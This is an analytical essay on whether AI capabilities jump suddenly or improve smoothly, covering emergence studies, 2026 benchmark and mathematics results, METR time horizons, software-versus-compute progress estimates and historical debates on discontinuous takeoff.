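Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Training starts from random parameter values, set by a number called the seed, and developers usually train a large model only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from 200 different seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.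 Someone who had trained only one model of each size could easily have reported a jump.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They found a similar split when they reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news text and exam questions. Much of that split reflected whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format at all, a more basic skill than the exams are meant to test.

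*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. It uses Pythia, a public series of models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one test, the model has to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gives to the right number stays tiny for much of training, then rises sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a time that varies by seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

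The rise coincides with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Attention is spread almost evenly before the change, but afterwards, in some parts of the network, it concentrates on exactly the tokens needed for copying. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the attention patterns of 16 such parts into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the improvement, so a specific internal change caused the jump. In an artificial task where the team knew the right pattern in advance, nudging the model towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate, which suggests that finding the pattern is the hard part. However, these are small models and simple skills, and nobody has shown that an ability like planning a research project arrives in the same way.

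### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Sudden gains in single skills are compatible with smooth loss if there are enough of them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that what a model learns consists of separate skills or facts, each of which it has either learned or not. Some are useful in a great many sentences and others hardly ever, and the model learns the most useful first. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after n skills:

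reducible loss ∝ n^−α

This is a power law, like those researchers fit to real models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills removes only about 17% of the reducible loss. But the rarer skills, which models learn later, can be as useful to a user as the common ones.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" includes a toy problem made up of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a long string of ones and zeros is odd or even. The hundredth puzzle appears about 630 times less often than the first. The loss on any one puzzle stays flat and then drops, but the drops come at different times, so the total loss falls smoothly.

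The pattern is less clear in real text. As the Pythia models got larger, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once, but concede that learning might simply be gradual. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel instead of one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that Michaud and colleagues' 2023 model predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. The theory shows how loss can fall smoothly while skills appear suddenly, but it is far from established as an account of how large language models learn.

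*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks for anyone who thinks they have found an emergent ability: use a continuous score, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for something inside the model that changes before the visible jump. Outsiders can't inspect the inside of the leading closed models, but they can look for intermediate scores, which help interpret two striking cases from 2026.

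### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1%.

The best score at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026), writing in *Research & Development World*. The next releases made no difference: the personal site ddxgz gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, which The Decoder describes as four times the previous record, so somebody had already got to about 7.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according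 to posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. (All these are results on the standard setup.)

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change", but the intermediate scores suggest a less abrupt improvement. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady gains in capability move a benchmark score along an S-curve, so going from 0.5% to 7.5% takes as much improvement as going from 20% to 80%, and twice as much as going from 30.2% to 62.7%. By this measure, the biggest advance came while the scores were still very low.

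The whole climb was still fast. If ARC-AGI-3 is as sensitive to capability as the original ARC-AGI, going from 0.5% to 79% takes a gain of about 32 points on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 came out more than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores only 20 points higher on that index. Either the new test is much more sensitive, or models improved at this kind of task faster than they had been improving in general. Practice may have helped, since the ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on many tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks.

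The same trained model can also score very differently depending on how people run it. With the standard setup, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. With a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort.

Once a frontier model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to solve the games but need many more actions than people. Success in a single game may therefore be close to all-or-nothing, as with the toy puzzles, while the average rises as models solve more games. The ARC-AGI-3 scores look like a very steep climb through a range where the score is sensitive, but too few have been published to rule out a smaller jump within that range.

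### Open problems in mathematics

In December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis of the 100 open problems that mathematics papers mention most. Thirty-two of them had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

AI's mathematical ability rose in visible stages. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that by late March 2026, AI had helped solve about 50 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though many of those 50 were obscure. Later, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard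 to grade AI answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. Around the end of July, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade.

A steady rise in AI ability could produce a burst of solutions to famous open problems. Problems that people can solve do not stay open for long, so those still open in 2026 were all beyond what mathematicians had managed. An AI that improves steadily will solve none of them while it is weaker than the best mathematicians, but it may solve many in quick succession once it passes that level.

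Repeated attempts make abilities appear even more suddenly. A search for a proof that a computer can check needs only one success, unlike a 50-step task, where every step must be right. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of working, 50 attempts have a 0.5% chance of producing a proof. If each has a 1% chance, 50 attempts have a 40% chance. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten results cost less than $2,000 per solution. At that price, 50 attempts would cost less than $100,000.

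Willison also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that money on without success. One commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried, and pointed out that AI had by then solved only 3 of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's list. Some of the later surge may therefore reflect more attempts as well as better models.

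METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) judged that mathematics had probably sped up, but called counting solved problems a crude measure. On a website that tracks Erdős's problems, 111 changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. This is much less of a concern for the most famous problems, because thousands of people would know about an earlier solution.

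The number of solutions clearly jumped, while the underlying ability seems to have risen quickly past the level needed to solve many of the problems. This judgement rests on a handful of milestones, and nobody has a continuous measure of skill at research mathematics that could show whether a smaller jump in ability occurred in mid-2026.

### Sudden effects from steady gains

For people affected by AI, it may make little difference whether an ability jumped or rose gradually past a threshold. Suppose an employee takes eight hours to do a 50-step job and one hour to check an AI's attempt at it. If the attempt fails, the employee has to do the whole job. Trying the AI first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than one time in eight.

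At 95% accuracy per step, the AI succeeds 7.7% of the time, and trying it first raises the average time to 8.4 hours. At 97% it succeeds 22% of the time, and the average falls to 7.3 hours. At 99% the average falls to 4.2 hours. A sensible manager would reject the first model and adopt the second, although their accuracy per step differs by only two percentage points. Other employers with similar jobs would make much the same calculation, and they can all use a new model on the day it is released.

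## How fast frontier AI has improved and what drove it

How soon AI crosses thresholds like these depends on how fast its capabilities improve. The main public measures of that improvement, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both show faster progress since about 2024.

### Time horizons

METR's original data showed the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time did not change, but recent growth looked faster.

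| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Changing the tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the line between them is steeper. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

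The measurements became very noisy as models approached the top of the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

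The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year. The rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September also implies a doubling about every four months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

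METR's time horizons probably exaggerate how much AI progress has sped up since 2024. METR's method assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so its successors started in the range where the horizon is easy to lengthen.

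It can't explain all of it, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already left the easy stretch by early 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling roughly every hundred days. (The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from two months to five.)

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another weakness in METR's method, which treats the measured times humans take to complete tasks as exact. Allowing for errors in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon. Whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks remains untested, and if it did, the doubling time would be wrong too.

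### Work that is harder to check

These numbers come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks better than work like choosing a research direction, where a good choice may take months to show results. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations.

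METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR (2026) notes that none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so an AI with a three-year time horizon might not be able to do a three-year job.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap alone doesn't mean that progress is slow, because real-work horizons could start lower and grow just as fast. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Although this is only four months of data from one company, it is a reason not to assume that all kinds of work follow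 METR's curve.

### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of task. It estimates how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is, so Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks when models outgrow the old ones. It uses models tested on both old and new benchmarks to keep the scores on one scale.

Epoch AI believes that the index has risen faster since early 2024, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Many people were saying around then that pre-training had hit a wall. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

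### Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like a second acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, Mythos delivered about six months of progress in two months.

The size of the change depends heavily on where the new trend begins. When Anthropic started it at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, but the 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos.

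Outsiders converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale so that it could be compared with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that it was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so Mythos could be a leap for Anthropic but about what was expected from the industry. Todd guessed that the two indexes gave different results because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, but a commenter on Todd's article pointed out that both results used the same Anthropic data. Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks might still favor its models, but it can't explain why the two comparisons differ.

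Mythos may also have been a much bigger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that Anthropic trained it with around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute, so Anthropic may just have returned to that trend. In that case, growth would continue at the old rate after a single jump. Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's smaller model line, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was on the old trend, which fits this explanation. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, not from AI help.

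Results from later models make a single jump less likely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's November chart of Anthropic's scores and found that the points fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before. This is weak evidence, because a curve with both a jump and a new slope can fit the data more easily than a curve with only one of them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR, after an assessment inside Anthropic, also estimated recent progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

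Time horizons don't yet show such a doubling in the pace of progress. If five index points are worth one doubling of the horizon, as they were when Epoch AI launched its index, then at 15.5 points a year the horizon would double about every four months, and at the 29 points a year on METR's chart of Anthropic's models, about every two. METR's latest figure for the doubling time, 3.6 months, is close to the slower rate. But it covers other companies too, and a trend fitted over several years would hide a recent change, so it doesn't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic. Mythos looks to me mostly like a catch-up with a larger model, but the models since then have probably improved faster than the old trend.

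### Splitting progress into compute and software

Yearly growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in software efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Growth in software efficiency is much less certain. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters, using three estimates explained below. The last column compares logarithms because the two factors multiply.

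| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 8.6× | 34% |
| 2.8× | 12× | 42% |
| 10× | 41× | 62% |

The figure of 2.8 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 103 transformers and 127 other language models, many of them LSTMs, the standard network before the transformer. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's in which the passing of time has the same effect as more parameters and more data. This gives a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer using old methods would have to increase compute to match the new ones. They estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, and that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

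This method assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers, and it is hard to tell from the fit which of the two made their models better. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. A co-author of the 2024 paper, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

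Other researchers fix a level of capability and plot the least training compute any model needed to reach it each year. This method requires fewer assumptions, but companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long. That can leave only a handful of models to fit a line through, so the slope can be almost anything, and some benchmarks imply an efficiency gain of 30,000-fold a year. Even without the most extreme results, the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

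None of these estimates fully captures post-training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The newsletter's best guess, which is meant to include it, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gives a lower figure of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much better on MMLU.

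An efficiency gain of 10-fold a year is somewhat doubtful. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Both models are transformers, and the changes between them look too modest to explain so large a gain.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Newer ways of encoding word order, keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and adjusting parameters during training each cut compute by less than a factor of two. If the components worked independently, they and the switch from LSTMs should together have cut compute by a factor of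 21.7. The measured factor was 7.9, so the improvements partly overlap.

Adding rough published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

They suspected that some inventions save more compute in bigger models. To test this, they trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. Some of the transformers had modern components and others had components typical of 2017. For the LSTMs and the older transformers, the fitted curves were:

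LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

2017-style transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The modern transformer's exponent, −0.093, is almost the same as the older transformer's, so the refinements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. To match the transformer's loss, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Ten times the compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. With these constants, the advantage is about 14-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 1,400-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

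The switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule instead. The mistake wasted little compute in the range that Kaplan had tested, but a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 compute budget. Early transformers trained by Kaplan's rule therefore had a smaller advantage over LSTMs, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 352-fold.

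| Change | Saving at the 2023 budget | Share of total gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total works out to 2.1-fold a year. The estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times that total. The difference might come from better data, smaller inventions that the team did not test, or errors in either figure.

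Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains. They also argued that progress would have slowed after the transformer's release if a single invention had produced most of the gains, and that it did not clearly slow. But if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the invention because developers keep training bigger models.

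Estimates of software progress then depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times more compute and invents nothing new, its software efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. But the model is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that baseline its software hasn't improved since the first year.

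I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 3,360. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain is more robust, since it held throughout the sensitivity tests.

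### Better data

The study by Gundlach and colleagues includes no experiments on training data, which may be its biggest omission. Developers used to train on almost unfiltered web pages. They now select the text carefully and add synthetic data (text written by other models), often for the tasks they want a model to do well.

Distillation, one way to use a stronger model's output, trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. The smaller model takes little compute to train, but the larger one has to be trained first. Counting only the DistilBERT run would show a roughly 30-fold gain in efficiency, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have reached the same capability from scratch with that much compute.

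Epoch AI's newsletter attributes most software progress to better data, partly because capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that. But in some studies, researchers tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues also cite tests in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the best new dataset did better. I think data quality explains a large part of recent gains, but nobody has separated its yearly contribution from that of better algorithms.

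### If compute grew more slowly

Developers can increase training compute by buying better chips, spending more or training for longer. Todd estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year, which gives a fixed budget about 1.43 times more compute each year. For compute to grow 4.1-fold a year, higher spending and longer training must together supply a further factor of 2.9. If all of that came from spending, a $1 billion training run would be followed by a $24 billion run three years later. Training time can't keep growing for many years either. A three-month run that doubled in length every year would take two years after three doublings, and its methods would be out of date before it finished. Prices may not keep falling, since rental prices for compute rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

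Suppose that spending and training time stopped growing, while prices kept falling at the historical rate and software progress continued unchanged. The next table assumes that each doubling of the time horizon requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and it starts from a pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

| Software gain per year | Effective compute growth after the slowdown | Speed compared with before | Time horizon doubles every |
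|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 3.0× | 51% | 7.1 months |
| 2.8× | 4.0× | 57% | 6.3 months |
| 10× | 14× | 72% | 5.0 months |

So progress would continue even if spending froze, but the trend would move back towards the seven-month doubling of 2019 to 2025, or to something faster if software is improving as quickly as Epoch AI's newsletter suggests. These figures are rough because they ignore any effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on how much effective compute each doubling needs. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because, as Ord also argues, reinforcement learning would stop being cheap to scale up. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

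The table may be too optimistic, because software progress might slow. For the developer who invents nothing new, cutting compute growth from 4.1-fold to 1.43-fold a year would reduce the apparent software gain over an LSTM from 63% a year to about 13%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this possibility seriously, but counts METR's failure to find bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against it. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so we can't tell from its record what would happen if the growth stopped.

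Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to discover. For example, in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule and Chinchilla's gave similar results, so a developer limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to switch to Chinchilla's.

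## Arguments for and against a discontinuous jump

Forecasts like these extend recent trends, so they would fail if progress suddenly jumped. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record that has been rising by two units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

### How often technologies jump

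AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The team looked for jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. It found ten events that caused such jumps, in 12 of the 38 trends. Because the team picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the share is probably lower for technologies in general.

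Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest discontinuous jumps. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added another 11 doublings at once. At the old pace, those doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years, and AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

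The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was 400 years ahead of the trend in Royal Navy warships, assuming linear or exponential growth. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that warships had been growing faster than exponentially. If that accelerating trend is the right one to extend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The estimated size of a jump can therefore depend heavily on which trend the analyst extends.

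The survey includes two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates of image-recognition programs around 2012, when the neural network AlexNet arrived. Neither trend jumped by even ten years' worth of progress, although the image data went back only two years before AlexNet.

AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, ten years of progress in a single jump, is very demanding for AI. If models gain about 15 points a year on a capability index, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, and GPT-5 is only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A jump of one or two years would fall below this threshold, but it could still leave governments and rival developers badly unprepared.

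Jumps also tend to come with faster progress afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

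### Chimpanzees and humans

Even if jumps are rare, AI might be unusually prone to them. Christiano, who expects smooth progress, thinks the best argument for this is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are biologically very similar, and only about seven million years of evolution separate them. Yet humans build reactors and spacecraft, and chimpanzees can't do these things even badly. A small change in design can therefore greatly increase ability, and AI developers might find such a change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calculates that seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period is proportionally equivalent to about one year of the history of AI since 1955.

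The argument from human evolution is weak because it assumes that AI developers work as evolution did. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both, but there was no selection pressure for them. AI developers want useful systems and will adopt such changes as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the management had neglected something obvious.

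Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Abilities that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for it. He concludes that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain makes many fields accessible at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepts that the path may look different when developers aim directly for generality, but objects that nobody has shown it would be smooth.

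Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable as hominids evolved, presumably because the wiring had improved. A bigger brain uses more energy, so evolution enlarges it only if the extra tissue is worth having, and hominid brains kept growing. Yudkowsky warns against treating this growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain provides.

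AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, raises another doubt: humans may owe much of their success to language and to sharing discoveries in groups, so individual brains may have improved less than that success suggests. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at practically any intellectual task.)

Models in 2026 have solved famous open problems and completed software tasks that take people days, though they fail at research judgement and much ordinary office work. This is evidence against the chimpanzee analogy, which also implies that AI a little short of human generality would be almost useless. A further jump is still possible, but it would start from AI that is already useful.

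### One missing insight

Another argument is that general intelligence depends on a simple idea that nobody has found yet. For this to cause a jump, the idea has to be simple enough to arrive more or less whole, and a system that has most of the other pieces but lacks the idea has to get little of the benefit. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. His examples from AI are DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He says AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little new technology.

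AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. Christiano argues that in AlphaGo's case, too few people had been interested in Go to fill in the intermediate steps, so one serious effort could leap ahead. He expects far fewer such surprises once companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI.

The transformer is a good test of whether a single insight could cause a discontinuous jump, since it may be the most important idea in the history of language models. Its advantage over older networks grew as developers trained larger models, so even an important insight can improve capabilities gradually if most of its value appears only at large scale. An idea that gave its full benefit immediately on existing chips would be more disruptive, and the transformer's history doesn't rule out such an idea.

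Deep learning may already be the missing idea and only need more compute and refinement. In that case, the insight itself can't cause another jump.

### A threshold for self-improvement

In a 2008 blog debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how fast AI would transform the world. Hanson expected gradual change over decades or longer, as with farming and industry, with each invention helping people make others. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years.

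The debate, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book, began with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. Its tools improve one another so quickly that it hopes to overtake the rest of the economy. Hanson compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer of the 1960s who wanted to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's ideas were influential, but his group did not leave everyone else behind. (Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely.)

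Yudkowsky's argument depends on three assumptions. AI must be able to do better computer science than the people who built it. It must be able to get large gains from chips it already has or can rent, without waiting for new factories. And each gain must improve its research enough to keep the process going. If all three hold, he argues, there is a sharp threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to a very different outcome from 1.001.

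Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" that past trends came from researchers who thought at human speed. He imagines minds that run a million times faster, so that 20.9 hours of ordinary time would give them as much thinking time as the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing. He says it would be strange if these minds still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of computer hardware. This is a good reason not to treat a historical growth rate as a law of nature, although factories and experiments would not speed up by the same factor.

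Christiano replies that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. People and AI can share research work, so AI can speed up progress well before it can do the whole job. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that as AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer hours of human labour, and that going from a few minutes to none makes little difference. The threshold would be sharp only if AI were of little use to researchers until it could replace them completely.

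The nuclear example is also less sudden than it sounds. After a thousand rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of the original neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies them by 2.7. The outcomes become very different only after many rounds, and a round of AI research lasts far longer than one in a reactor.

Some thresholds do produce jumps, as Grace's account of transatlantic flight shows. In 1903 the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes needed another 16 years to gain the range, and they got faster in the meantime. The first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years ahead of the trend.

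Grace thinks that someone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. For AI, this suggests tracking how much of the research process AI can do, even while overall progress looks normal.

### Idle chips and unused knowledge

A single discovery might also let developers suddenly use an overhang, meaning resources that already exist. For example, the chips used to train the first AI able to replace human researchers could run a huge number of copies of it as soon as training ends.

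But copying a new model onto many chips causes a jump only if the chips were doing nothing comparable beforehand. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Its developer can copy it to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if last month's model was nearly as good and already running on the same chips, each copy of the new model adds only the difference between the two, so copying can only magnify a jump in capability that already exists.

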